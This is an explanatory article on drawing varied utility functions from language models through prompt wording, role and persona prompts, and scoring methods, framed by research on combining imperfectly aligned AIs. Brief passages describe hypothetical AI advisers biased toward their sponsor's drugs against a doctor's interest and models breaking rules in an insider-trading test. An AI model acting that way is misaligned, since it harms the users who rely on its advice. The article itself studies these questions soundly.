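# Eliciting diverse utility functions from language models by varying prompts

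## Utility functions, prompts and the idea of combining imperfect models

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what people want. Researchers can also get them from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have a model score a list of films or moral scenarios and treat the scores as a utility function.

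A language model asked to rate films as an average viewer gives different scores than when asked to rate them as a fan of action films, so varying the prompt can elicit many utility functions from one model. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* to test whether a weighted mix of many imperfect raters comes closer to a person's preferences than the best single rater does.

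### What the numbers mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains utility with the example of someone planning a long walk. The walker has two possible actions, taking an umbrella or leaving it at home, but cannot control the state of the world, which is either rain or no rain. The action and the state together determine the outcome, and the utility function scores it: 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry but carrying the umbrella, and 0 for getting wet.

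Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it gives 5 whether or not it rains, so the walker should take it.

Now double every score and add 3. The three outcomes score 23, 13 and 3. Leaving the umbrella comes to 11 and taking it to 13, and the advice is the same as before. This is true in general. Adding a constant moves the expected utility of every action by the same amount, and multiplying by a positive number stretches every gap by the same factor, so neither can change which action comes out ahead. The two sets of numbers describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. (Multiplying by a negative number would turn the preferences upside down.)

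Other changes can alter the best choice, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. If the outcomes score 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, the ranking is the same. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home. A model that ranks everything as its user does can therefore still give bad advice if it gets the relative sizes of the gaps wrong.

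Because the scale of a utility function can be chosen freely, it is hard to add up the utilities of different people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nothing guarantees that one person's 10 is worth the same as another's. This is a serious problem when the aim is to divide resources fairly. It is less serious when the aim is to reproduce one particular person's preferences from several raters' numbers, because we can test whether the raters' scales are weighted correctly by checking the total against that person's preferences.

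### From a prompt to a profile

Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in large amounts of text. A prompt is the text that someone gives the trained model. The model turns it into probabilities for possible continuations, and the software draws a reply from them. This process contains no table of utilities. The LessWrong essay *alignment as equilibrium design* describes a trained model as a policy, a mapping from prompts to distributions over text, and says it is not "a moral agent with an explicit utility function".

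Researchers build the utility function from the model's answers. They fix a list of items, put the same instruction before each, and ask for only a number. In the basic film prompt of Collina and colleagues, the model has to answer as an average viewer with common tastes and give an integer from 0, for a film it would hate, to 100, for an all-time favourite. If the answers for three films are 80, 55 and 30, dividing each by 100 gives the list 0.80, 0.55, 0.30, which is the model's profile under that prompt. Another prompt, with the same model and films, might yield a second profile, such as 0.70, 0.75, 0.20.

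The researchers want to match a target, which is a list of numbers for the same items. For films, the target is each film's average rating by human viewers. A profile's alignment error is its distance from the target.

A profile covers only the items on the list, while a utility function in the umbrella sense covers every pair of an action and a state. In the experiments, the items are films that someone could watch or acts in particular situations, and they stand in for those pairs.

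### Where the idea comes from

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the goals of the people they serve. Most alignment research tries to align one system at a time. Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Aaron Roth and Mirah Shi of the University of Pennsylvania and Emily Ryu of Cornell University start from the possibility that no single system will be fully aligned. Training may fail, or the company that builds the system may have its own aims. Better training methods do not help a user if the company has little reason to apply them on her behalf. They ask whether that user could still get the benefits of an aligned AI by using several AIs that are misaligned in different ways.

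The authors answer with theorems showing that competition between the providers can leave the user about as well off as a single aligned AI would, if some mix of the AIs' utility functions comes close to the user's. The experiments with prompts test whether this condition is plausible. They don't involve competition, which the authors simulate separately with small tables of utilities.

Collina and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 18 September 2025 and a revision on 2 February 2026. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, as *Alignment via Competition*, with tests on film ratings and moral judgements. Their abstract for ICML 2026, another large conference, adds a test that compares language models' opinions with people's answers to opinion surveys. The theory in that paper assumes a single user. In February 2026, four of the five authors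 extended the work to many users who want different things in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which studies when competition can serve all of them at once.

### Two drug makers and a doctor

The main example is a doctor who consults AI systems built or sponsored by drug companies about treatments. Each system favours better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours its sponsor's drugs.

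As an invented example, suppose the doctor values drug A at 0.6 and drug B at 0.4 for a typical patient. The model from drug A's maker scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and the model from drug B's maker scores them 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose also that some patients have a kidney problem that lowers drug A's value by 0.3 for the doctor and both models.

| | Drug A, typical patient | Drug B, typical patient | Drug A, kidney problem | Drug B, kidney problem |
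| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Model from drug A's maker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Model from drug B's maker | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two models | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The model from drug B's maker ranks the drugs in the wrong order for a typical patient. The model from drug A's maker ranks them correctly but makes the gap four times too wide, so it still scores drug A higher for the kidney patient, who would do better on drug B. The average of the two models equals the doctor's own values in every column, because their biases in each drug's score sum to zero.

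### The market alignment condition

Collina and colleagues call the general form of this "market alignment". Let u(a, y) be the user's utility when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the utility functions of k AI systems, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state y:

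**| w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε**

The weights set how much each AI counts in the mix. No weight can be negative, since a negative weight would count an AI's preferences in reverse. The user does not have to know or compute the weights, because in the theory it is enough that they exist.

The offset c is included because adding a constant leaves preferences unchanged. The offset is zero in the table, but it would be needed if each maker's model added 0.3 to its sponsor's drug and scored the rival drug accurately. For the typical patient, one model would then give the two drugs 0.9 and 0.4, and the other would give them 0.6 and 0.7. The averages are 0.75 and 0.55, each 0.15 too high, so an offset of −0.15 brings them back to the doctor's 0.6 and 0.4.

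The error ε is the largest gap that remains, over all actions and states. In the drug example it is zero. A worst-case measure like this is strict: a mix that matches the user on 999 outcomes and misses badly on one has a large ε. (The experiments mostly use mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps, which is more forgiving of a rare large miss.)

A mix of AIs is a non-negative combination if every weight is zero or more, and a convex combination if the weights also add up to 1. Requiring them to add up to 1 is mostly a convenience. If the total is below 1, the remaining weight can go to an imaginary AI that scores everything 0. A total above 1 only loosens the error bounds in one group of the theorems.

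The set of all convex combinations is called the convex hull. If the two scores for a typical patient are coordinates, each model is a point. The models in the table are at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), and their convex hull is the straight line between them. The doctor, at (0.6, 0.4), is at the midpoint. A colleague at (0.75, 0.25) is also on the line, and a mix with three quarters of the weight on the model from drug A's maker matches that point exactly. A doctor at (1, 0) is beyond the end of the line, and the best mix misses each score by 0.1. Adding a third model off the line would make the hull a triangle. The same idea applies to 1,000 items, where each point has 1,000 coordinates.

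Adding a model can enlarge the hull but never shrink it, which is why the authors describe their condition as easier to meet as more diverse models become available. The models must be diverse because a hundred copies of one model are all the same point.

The hull also does not protect against a bias that all the models share. Suppose the earlier example, in which each maker adds 0.3 to the value of its own drugs, also includes a generic drug that neither maker sells. The doctor and both models value the generic at 0.65, which makes it the doctor's first choice for a typical patient, but the plain average of the models ranks drug A first, at 0.75. The smallest ε that any choice of weights and offset can achieve is 0.075, and the mix that achieves it still ranks drug A above the generic. The paper's example avoids this problem by assuming that all the relevant drug companies are in the market.

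### Why prompts can stand in for separate systems

Commercial rivalry is one way to meet the condition. Failed attempts at alignment are another. Suppose every developer aims at the user's true utility function and misses at random, so that each AI's score for an outcome is an independent draw whose expected value is the user's own. Any one AI may be far off, but the errors tend to cancel in the average. Collina and colleagues prove that, with equal weights and no offset, the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of AIs exceeds

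**(ln(2 × number of actions × number of states) − ln δ) / (2ε²)**

With 10 actions, 10 states, an allowed error of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, 415 AIs are enough. Having 10,000 pairs of actions and states instead of 100 raises this only to 645, but halving the allowed error raises it from 415 to 1,659. The weak point is the assumption that the AIs' misses cancel out on average. If developers' methods all err in the same direction, the average converges to the wrong values however many AIs there are.

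Testing this in practice would require many separately built AIs that all aim at the same preferences. Training a hundred language models would be extremely expensive, while writing a hundred prompts for one model costs very little. Each paraphrase prompt, which rewords an instruction but keeps its intended meaning, therefore stands in for a developer's imperfect attempt to capture what the user wants. The substitute is rough because all the profiles come from the same trained model and share whatever slant its training gave it, and rewording a prompt about films does not give the model a drug company's motives. "Eliciting diverse utility functions from language models by varying prompts" also tests role prompts, which have the model judge as a particular kind of person, such as a utilitarian philosopher or a fan of comedies. It describes its experiments as "very simple and stylized".

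The researchers choose a set of items, such as 1,000 short moral scenarios, and a target that gives each item a number. They write a basic prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewords it a hundred times. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, scores every item under every prompt, which gives a hundred profiles, one set of scores per prompt. The researchers then fit non-negative weights that bring the mix of profiles closest to the target on four fifths of the items and measure the error on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been held out once. They do this for pools of one to a hundred profiles, and at each size they compare the fitted mix with the best single profile and the plain average. On both films and moral scenarios, the mix fitted to all hundred profiles had less than half the error of the best single profile.

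## Writing prompts that make one model judge differently

A mix of profiles can outperform its best member only if the profiles differ, so researchers with a single model need instructions that change its scores. They can reword one instruction, give the model a role, tell it which value to prioritize, or describe a particular person in detail.

### How wording changes a score

The probability a language model gives each possible answer depends on the whole prompt, including the role, the description of the scale and the title of the film. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, write this as p(r | q, π), the probability of response r given the question q and the description π of the person answering. Changing the person's description while keeping the question the same shifts the probabilities.

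As an invented example, suppose a model rating a car-chase film as an average viewer answers 60 with probability 0.3, 70 with probability 0.5 and 80 with probability 0.2. Its expected score is 69. As a fan of romances, it might answer 30, 40 or 50 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the expected score drops to 38. (Two runs of the same prompt can also give different answers, and researchers have to separate that noise from the effect of the wording.)

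A prompt's wording can change a model's judgment even when it should not. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models gave verdicts on moral scenarios. Telling a scenario from a different perspective flipped 21 to 27% of the verdicts, and wording that nudged the model towards or away from blame flipped 9 to 12%.

Some models' judgments don't change with the prompt, at least on some questions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reworded a published scenario about insider trading in morally irrelevant ways. Four models' decisions varied a lot with the wording, but Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rules in 27,000 trials. These three may have firm dispositions, or their training may have taught them to recognise the scenario. Researchers who test their prompts on a famous dilemma might therefore see no variation, even if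 the same prompts would change the scores of less familiar items.

### Rewording one instruction

The cheapest way to build a pool is to have a second model write it. For moral scenarios, Collina and colleagues started from an instruction to judge as an everyday person who relies on "gut feeling and intuition, not formal theories". A few fragments show what changed when GPT-4.1 reworded this instruction and the one for films:

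| Part of the prompt | Basic instruction | Rewordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges the scenario | "an everyday person with common sense" | "someone who thinks with their heart rather than formal logic"; "a person who uses everyday reasoning" |
| What a film score of 0 means | "you would absolutely hate it" | "terrible"; "unwatchable" |
| What a film score of 100 means | "one of your all-time favorites" | "masterpiece"; "perfect film" |

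The rewordings only roughly preserve the intended meaning. Everyday reasoning is not the same as gut feeling, and many people have a favourite film they would never call a masterpiece. These differences in meaning are useful here because the rewordings stand in for developers' imperfect attempts.

A new profile is useful only if some scores change proportionally more than others. If the word "masterpiece" lowers every score by 10%, the new profile adds nothing to a non-negative combination, because the weights can already scale the original profile. The new profile adds something if the word lowers the scores of silly comedies more than those of serious dramas.

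Rewording a prompt seems to add little variety to what models write. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to get eight different answers to requests such as "Tell me a riddle". They repeated the request, paraphrased it each time, added an instruction to give unique answers, or asked for a different answer with the earlier ones still in the model's context. They counted two answers as the same if a user who had seen one would gain nothing from the other. Paraphrasing and the instruction to be unique helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer with the earlier ones in context produced about as much variety as eight human writers did.

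The three models in that comparison, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, are now old. The result also concerns open-ended text, not scores. Eight paraphrases could all produce the same car recommendation and still change that car's score from 70 to 80. But the successful method suggests writing the prompts in a better way, by showing the second model the rewordings it has already produced and asking for a different one.

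### Giving the model a role

Collina and colleagues repeated their experiments with six roles for each set of items. For moral scenarios, the roles were a utilitarian (who judges an act by its consequences), a deontologist (by duties and rules), a virtue ethicist (by character), a legal analyst, a social justice advocate and an "everyday intuitionist". For films, they were fans of action, comedy, drama, science fiction, thrillers and romance. The action fan, for example, loves "fast-paced films, intense sequences, and big set pieces". Rewording the six prompts in each set brought the pool back up to 100.

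The moral roles change both who is judging and what the score measures. For the utilitarian, 100 means "maximally beneficial". The legal analyst must "ignore moral considerations and focus only on the law", and 100 means that an act is clearly legal. Someone who drops an old friend for being poor has broken no law, so the legal analyst should give a score near 100 and the virtue ethicist a score near 0. Rewording the everyday-person instruction a hundred times would probably not produce a gap this large.

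In the moral experiments, the target is the set of scores the model gives under the basic everyday-person instruction. One of the six roles, the everyday intuitionist, sounds much like that person, so it may be too close to the target. A stricter test would leave this role out.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how far roles move moral scores. They gave 15 models 100 character descriptions and the 30 questions of a standard moral psychology questionnaire, which asks for answers from 0 to 5. They asked each question ten times per character and averaged the answers. If μ(p, q) is the average answer to question q as character p, and μ̄(q) is its mean over all P characters, the spread on that question is the standard deviation

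**τ(q) = √( (1/P) × Σₚ (μ(p, q) − μ̄(q))² )**

The average of τ(q) over the 30 questions is the model's "moral susceptibility". It ranged from about 0.66 to 1.04 across models, which corresponds to 13 to 21 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest is only 1.6 times the lowest, so switching to another model is unlikely to add much to the range of judgments that a pool of role prompts produces. Characters also shifted the model in different directions, with one raising its concern for authority and purity and another its concern for loyalty and fairness.

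Giving a model a role does not guarantee that it will judge as that role would. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that prompts meant to push a model's moral choices one way sometimes had the opposite effect. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the scores a model gives under a "utilitarian" prompt before treating them as a utilitarian's.

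### Naming a single value

A value anchor is a prompt that names one thing the respondent cares about but doesn't specify their other values. Rozen et al. (2025) tested whether such prompts produce coherent sets of values in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*

The researchers used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 basic values in a circle. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, and less about its opposites. For example, people who value independence often enjoy novelty but care less about conformity. Six models answered a 57-item questionnaire, with three items for each value. Each item described a person, and the model rated from 1 to 6 how much that person resembled it. The researchers ran five kinds of prompt 300 times each. The value-anchor prompt told the model to answer as a person who is, for instance, "protecting the natural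 environment from destruction or pollution".

To compare the results with people's, the researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of values and drew a map with strongly correlated values close together. They rotated the map to fit one made from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, then added up the squared distances between matching points, so a perfect match would score zero.

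| Prompt | What it adds to the questionnaire | Mismatch with the human map, across models and settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Name | A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Generated persona | A short biography written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | One value | 0.10–0.23 |

The value anchor had the lowest mismatch, or tied for it, in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and randomness setting. This is because models scored the named value highest, its neighbours on the circle almost as high, and more distant values progressively lower. The high score for the named value is expected, since the anchors and the questionnaire cover the same 19 values. The pattern in the other 18 is better evidence because the prompt did not mention them.

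The basic prompt produced very little variation. With it, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, which people rank 16th, and caring for people close to it 18th, which people rank first. Small changes to the wording made little difference in early tests, so a pool of paraphrases would probably have produced the same odd ranking.

### Describing a whole person

Researchers can also give the model a full biography. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONA*, created 1,586 synthetic people. They started with individual responses to a US Census Bureau survey, because ordinary census tables do not show which characteristics occur together in one person. GPT-4 removed about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. The researchers then drew personality traits from published statistics, added values and quirks from a list, and had GPT-4 write details such as lifestyle.

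They checked which details mattered by adding one attribute at a time to short descriptions and measuring how much the answers changed. No single attribute dominated. They also had 80 people imitate 20 of the personas, four per persona, and compared their choices with GPT-4's. Agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But these participants were also playing a part, so the test shows only that GPT-4 and people have similar ideas of what such a person would choose. Those ideas could come from the same stereotype.

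Abels and colleagues build short descriptions of real people from their answers to the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes to religion, authority, family and politics. A model then answers other survey questions as each person. They tested this on ten countries with 2026 models, including versions of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. For most pairs of model and country, the average over these personas was closer to the country's real average than answers from prompts that gave only a nationality or demographic details. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Most of the improvement came from the first few personas.

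The answers were still much less varied than people's. The researchers could increase the spread afterwards by adjusting the probabilities while keeping each average fixed. On a three-point scale, for example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 might become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. This helps imitate the spread of answers in a survey, but it doesn't diversify a pool of profiles made of average scores, because the averages don't change.

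Longer descriptions can make the pool less varied. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), adding attributes to personas brought the model's internal representations of them closer together. Simple personas also predicted responses to advertising, emails and social media posts better than detailed ones written by experts. The survey-based personas did well despite their length, perhaps because each sentence gave an attitude relevant to the questions. When a description gives a person's age and hobby instead, the model has to infer those attitudes, often from a stereotype.

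### How far prompts can spread the scores

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, compared persona prompts with combinations of reward models as ways to simulate users with different preferences. They used ten reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, to create 1,000 simulated users. Each user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the ten models' scores. They also prompted a single reward model with 1,000 descriptions of people. Both groups then chose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 requests.

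The prompted personas agreed with each other far more often than the simulated users did. One answer won a majority of the personas' votes on about 90% of requests, compared with about half for the simulated users. At least five of the eight answers received a vote on about 30% of requests with the personas, compared with 60% with the simulated users. The researchers describe the personas' preferences as "only half as diverse".

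The gap may be smaller with other models. Only one reward model was prompted, built on Llama 3, an open model from 2024, and reward models aren't designed to score answers as a stranger would. The simulated users are also no substitute for real people. Even so, a thousand descriptions produced less disagreement than mixtures of ten models, which is a reason not to judge a pool by its size.

Better prompts can recover some of the missing variety. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated search to improve code that writes personas. The code receives a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and two or three ways people might differ. It writes 25 personas, which then answer a questionnaire. The search scores each version of the code on six measures of how spread out the answers are, including the volume of their convex hull. Gemini 2.5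 Pro proposes changes to the code, and the search keeps versions that score well. After 500 rounds, the best version reached a hull volume of 0.36 on new questionnaires, compared with 0.24 for the best of four alternatives.

The researchers then compared 100 personas from each method with the answers of 1,000 real people to a personality test that the search had never used:

| Method | Share of the human range covered |
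| --- | --- |
| Names only | 28.1% |
| Invented life memories | 44.0% |
| Personas based on US population statistics | 51.5% |
| Code rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 to increase diversity | 54.1% |
| Code from the automated search | 62.9% |

In a related check with smaller samples, a new group of real people covered 91.1%, so even the best method left a large gap. The code also worked with newer models, and the hull volume rose to 0.47 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.61 with Qwen 3.5 27B.

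Many of the successful versions first chose evenly spread positions on each scale, such as very cautious and slightly impulsive, and only then wrote a person to fit each position. This can be done by hand. A model that has to invent "diverse people" without such a plan tends to return to agreeable, typical ones. The successful versions also described beliefs and decision habits instead of childhood memories. But the hull in this study has only two or three dimensions, one for each scale, so the people in a pool that fills it could still agree about most of a list of 1,000 films.

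### Spotting near-identical and stereotyped profiles

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the loss of variety "persona collapse" and give several ways to detect it. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had eight models answer 44 personality questions and judge 131 moral scenarios, all on five-point scales.

Near-identical profiles show up in a count of the answers that the pool really uses. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of personas giving each answer to an item, the effective number of answers is

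**E = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)**

This number is 5 if the personas use all five answers equally and 1 if they all give the same answer. If 90% answer 4 and 10% answer 3, it is about 1.2. On the moral scenarios, the average for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was 1.20, and all 1,144 personas agreed on 17 of the 131 scenarios.

The count has to come from the items the researchers plan to use. For example, CoSER-Llama-8B, a model specialised for role-play, chose the middle answer to 83.7% of the personality questions but had the widest range of any model on the moral scenarios.

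Stereotyping makes profiles within a group too similar and the groups too different from each other. In human data, answers vary much more within groups than between them, so gender or politics explains little of the variation. Researchers can calculate the share of variation that group membership explains in a pool of profiles and check whether it is well above the share in human data.

In Xiao and colleagues' study, the models that followed persona instructions most faithfully tended to exaggerate the personas' traits. The study compared personas meant to be high or low in a trait such as extraversion, and these models separated the two groups by more than six standard deviations. Psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge", and differences between human groups are usually between 0.1 and 0.5.

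Caricatures are a serious flaw when simulating a population, but they can be an advantage in a mix. A weighted average can be more moderate than the profiles it combines, but never more extreme. Suppose a user scores an action film at 0.6 and a romance at 0.5. An exaggerated action fan who scores them at 1.0 and 0.1 and an exaggerated romance fan who scores them at 0.2 and 0.9 average to exactly those scores. No weighted average of two mild viewers, one at 0.7 and 0.7 and the other at 0.8 and 0.6, can match the user's scores.

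The extreme profiles also have to differ in enough directions. If every profile lies somewhere between strict and lenient, the hull is close to a line, however long. Xiao and colleagues test for this by estimating how many independent ways nearby profiles differ in. Qwen3-4B's personas reached 80% of the regions occupied by people in the personality test, but nearby personas differed in about 7 ways, compared with about 14 for people. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped any model.

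Variety alone does not guarantee quality either. MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, gave the most varied personality answers of all, but its personas reached only 6% of the human regions. Most of that variety does not occur among people.

### Choosing prompts for the question

Paraphrases and role prompts imitate different causes of misalignment. Paraphrases are suited to testing whether many failed attempts at one goal fall on all sides of it. But the basic instruction may contain an error that every paraphrase repeats. Starting from several basic instructions written by different people would reduce that risk.

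Role prompts make copies of a model act more like companies with different goals. In the drug example, a researcher might tell one copy to advise on behalf of drug A's maker and another on behalf of drug B's. Rewording only the first prompt a hundred times would give a hundred advisers who favour drug A, and no non-negative weighting of their utilities could produce a preference for drug B. Value anchors are useful when nobody knows in advance which goals matter, since they can cover a recognised list of values one at a time. Descriptions based on survey answers make sense when the aim is to represent a real population.

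The prompts should never reveal the target. For example, a persona that lists a person's favourite films would be a poor test of whether a mix can discover that person's taste. Abels and colleagues avoid this problem by testing their personas on survey questions that were not used in the descriptions. Collina and colleagues found similar improvements with paraphrases and with roles, so their result does not depend on one way of writing the prompts.

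## Turning a model's answers into utility numbers

Once researchers have their prompts, they can measure a profile by asking the model to score each item, having it choose between pairs of items, or inferring utilities from its decisions under uncertainty. Some of these methods take far more computation than others, and they don't measure quite the same thing.

### Asking for a score

Collina and colleagues used direct scoring, with one film or scenario per question. They converted the 0–100 answers to a 0–1 scale for moral scenarios and, for films, to the 0–5 scale of the human ratings. Scoring 1,000 scenarios takes 1,000 short calls to the model per prompt, or 100,000 calls for a pool of 100 prompts.

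A single answer leaves out some of what the model's probabilities contain. Suppose a model answers 70 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4. Its most likely answer is 70. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, its expected score is

**s = Σ p(y) × y = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74**

An expected score of 74 out of 100 is 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reworded prompt raises the probability of 70 to 0.9, the expected score falls to 71 while the most likely answer stays at 70. A researcher who recorded only the most likely answer would conclude that the rewording had no effect. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument formally, and *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the expected score as standard.

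Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models judge pairs of chatbot replies and checked the results against people's preferences. Averaging a model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models scored each reply separately, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 72% to 79%.

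To calculate the expected score, researchers need access to the probabilities. Some companies hide them, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a commercial interface that shows only the 20 most likely continuations. Twenty is usually enough if the model favours a few scores. If the visible scores have a total probability of 0.95, the researcher can divide each probability by 0.95 so that they add up to 1. (Some models write numbers one digit at a time. The probability of 70 is then the probability of 7 times the probability that 0 follows it.)

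The alternative is to ask repeatedly and average the answers. In the example, a single answer has a standard deviation of 4.9 points and the average of ten has a standard error of about 1.5, but ten answers cost ten times as much. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each reply from several models and found that at least one rating in five differed from the most common one.

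Asking for the number alone usually works better than asking for an explanation first. Wang and colleagues found that expected scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases across models and settings. When GPT-4o explained its judgment before scoring, the average standard deviation of its scores on one benchmark fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation commits the model to one line of reasoning, so the probabilities after it no longer reflect the other lines it might have taken. With models that always reason before answering, researchers would have to sample several complete answers instead.

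### How models use the scale

A finer scale doesn't always produce finer answers. In the same study, GPT-4o's most likely scores for two replies were tied in 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and in 20% on a 99-point scale. On the 99-point scale, the model was probably using only a small set of numbers, such as multiples of 5 or 10. Its probabilities still contained the finer information. When the researchers rounded the expected scores on the 99-point scale to whole numbers, only 3% of pairs were tied.

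A model's preference for round numbers can strongly affect its scores on an unusual scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on many different scales, then converted all the grades to a range from 0 to 100. On scales from 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 6 to 7, about 15% of grades differed by more than 10 points from those on an ordinary 0–5 scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% differed by that much, probably because the model gave good answers a 7, which converts to only 80.

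Grades also differ between ordinary scales, though less often. Across the twelve alternatives in the main comparison, which included both common and odd scales, 14.2% of grades moved by more than 10 points. The rate was higher for tasks that call for judgment, such as grading writing, than for tasks with a checkable answer. Rounding may explain some of these shifts, because a model that gives whole marks out of 5 can only move in steps of 20 points. Even so, it is safer to use one scale for every prompt, because combining scores out of 5 with scores out of 100 would mix differences in values with differences in arithmetic.

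Models also differ in how much of a scale they use. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models spread their grades over most of the range, while Qwen3-235B gave nearly everything a grade close to 10. Changing the prompt raised or lowered the GPT-OSS models' grades but hardly changed how they ranked the solutions, and the rankings correlated above 0.9 across prompts. Two prompts can therefore produce noticeably different numbers even when the model's order of preference is almost the same.

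### Scoring items singly or together

A researcher could make fewer calls by listing fifty films in one prompt and asking for fifty scores. The model could then compare the films directly, but each score would also depend on the scores it had already written. If the first film gets 90, the model may give higher scores to the next few as well, and these errors don't cancel out across the list.

*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) examined this choice with a prediction task. The study showed language models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places, either in separate questions or all in one. Answers given together formed more coherent curves, but they fitted the original points less well and broke the rules stated in the prompt more often.

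They also tested a prompt that warned the models that the points did not determine a unique curve. When the questions were asked separately, this warning changed the predictions substantially, while an unrelated warning changed them little. When the models gave all the answers in one reply, the first warning's effect was much smaller. This is a reason to score items one at a time when the aim is to get different profiles from different prompts, since joint scoring may hide the differences. The result may not carry over from predicting curves to rating films, so anyone who needs the savings from joint scoring could score a sample of films both ways and compare. If films are scored jointly, shuffling the list between runs would help average out the influence of earlier scores on later ones.

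### Asking for a choice

A researcher can ask the model whether it prefers film A or film B, instead of asking it to rate each film on a scale. After the model has made many of these comparisons, the researcher looks for the utilities that best explain its choices.

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, assumes that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their utilities:

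**P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))**

If A and B have equal utilities, the probability of choosing A is 0.5, and it gets closer to 1 as A's utility rises above B's. The gap between the utilities is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. If the model chooses A in 8 of 10 trials, the odds are 8 to 2, and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of this gap. A 95% confidence interval for the chance that A wins runs from about 0.44 to 0.97, which corresponds to gaps from −0.2 to 3.7. If A won all ten, the best estimate of the gap would be infinite. Comparisons with other items make the estimates more precise. Suppose B beats C in 7 of 10 trials, a gap of ln(7/3), or 0.85. The gap between A and C should then be 1.39 + 0.85, or about 2.2, so A should beat C about 90% of the time. The researcher can check this prediction against the model's choices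 between A and C.

A Thurstone model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assumes that the utility of an item varies from one occasion to the next. Each item x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model chooses whichever item happens to have the higher utility on that occasion:

**P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. For a win rate of 0.8, the fraction in brackets has to equal 0.84. If both variances are 1, the gap between the averages is 0.84 × √2, or 1.19. The Bradley-Terry gap of 1.39 corresponds to the same win rate in different units, so utilities from the two models should be converted to the same units before they are pooled.

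### Utility Engineering

The best-known use of this method with language models is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. The models had to reply with only the letter A or B.

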